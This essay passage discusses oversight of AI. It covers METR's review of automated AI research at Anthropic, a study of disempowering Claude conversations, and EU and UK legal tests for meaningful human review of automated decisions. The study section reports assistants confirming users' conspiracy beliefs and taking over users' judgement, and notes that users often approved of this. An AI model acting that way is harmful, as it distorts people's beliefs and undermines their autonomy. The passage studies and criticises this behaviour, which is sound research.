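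In informal polls on Slack, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. This doesn't directly contradict a smaller speedup for the whole company, since speeding up one person's tasks doesn't speed up the company equally. But the polls are a reason not to measure human influence by asking staff how much they have. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys.

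Outsiders can check only part of METR's work because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful in support of its conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes checking harder, and said that publishing the details would be commercially damaging and help others go faster. Readers at least know that this evidence is missing. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence about automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, so a company can stop publishing when its figures become awkward.

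### Disempowerment in conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a loss of influence in people's private use of AI by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values.

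Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the team mostly rated the potential for harm. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, or write all of a user's romantic messages, which the user seems to send word for word. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one type of harm, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

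The team compared the model's ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level of each other. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, a rater that called every conversation mild would be within one level of the human rating except where people chose severe. Small error rates also matter because severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases, equal to most of the severe cases it found.

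The team also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This trend comes from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, and the team does not know what caused it. Different people may have started giving feedback, which could create a false trend, just as a change in the mix of trees can in a chronology. A change in topics could also raise the rate. If the share of relationship conversations rose by five percentage points and the share of software conversations fell by the same amount, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.35 percentage points, even if people talked about both topics in the same way as before.

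Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for the assistant to replace their judgement. Approval is a common indicator of whether an AI serves people well. The researchers suggest that either short-term approval is a poor guide to people's interests or people have a robust wish to defer.

Actual harm was harder to find. The team could identify it only from signs in the conversation, such as a user returning to say that an AI-written message they had sent wasn't like them. They found distorted beliefs of this kind in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, and treat both as lower bounds because people may not tell the assistant about their regrets. Regret is one of the few direct indicators available, but the method examines single conversations and would miss someone who hands over one small decision a day for a year.

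### The legal tests

European law already requires some of these distinctions. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid this rule just by having an employee sign each decision. The human review must be meaningful, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

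Courts have applied this to real cases. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for each applicant. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

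The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include some used to grade students. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and disregard or override their output.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automatic assessment of a person's characteristics. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

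These tests go well beyond counting signatures, but none of them requires planting errors to test the reviewer or sets a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch. A reviewer with full authority, good training and complete files could pass them while catching 16% of the machine's errors. In a dispute, results from planted errors or hidden recommendations would be much better evidence than a job description.

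Companies may have reasons not to collect that evidence. A lender that plants errors and finds that its reviewers miss most of them has evidence that its decisions may be unlawful. Skipping review at random is even riskier in the EU, because a loan refusal that nobody reviewed would be a solely automated decision. The UK now allows most such decisions if the person affected can learn about them, respond, contest them and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits apply to decisions that involve sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender therefore faces less legal risk if it admits that a machine makes its decisions.
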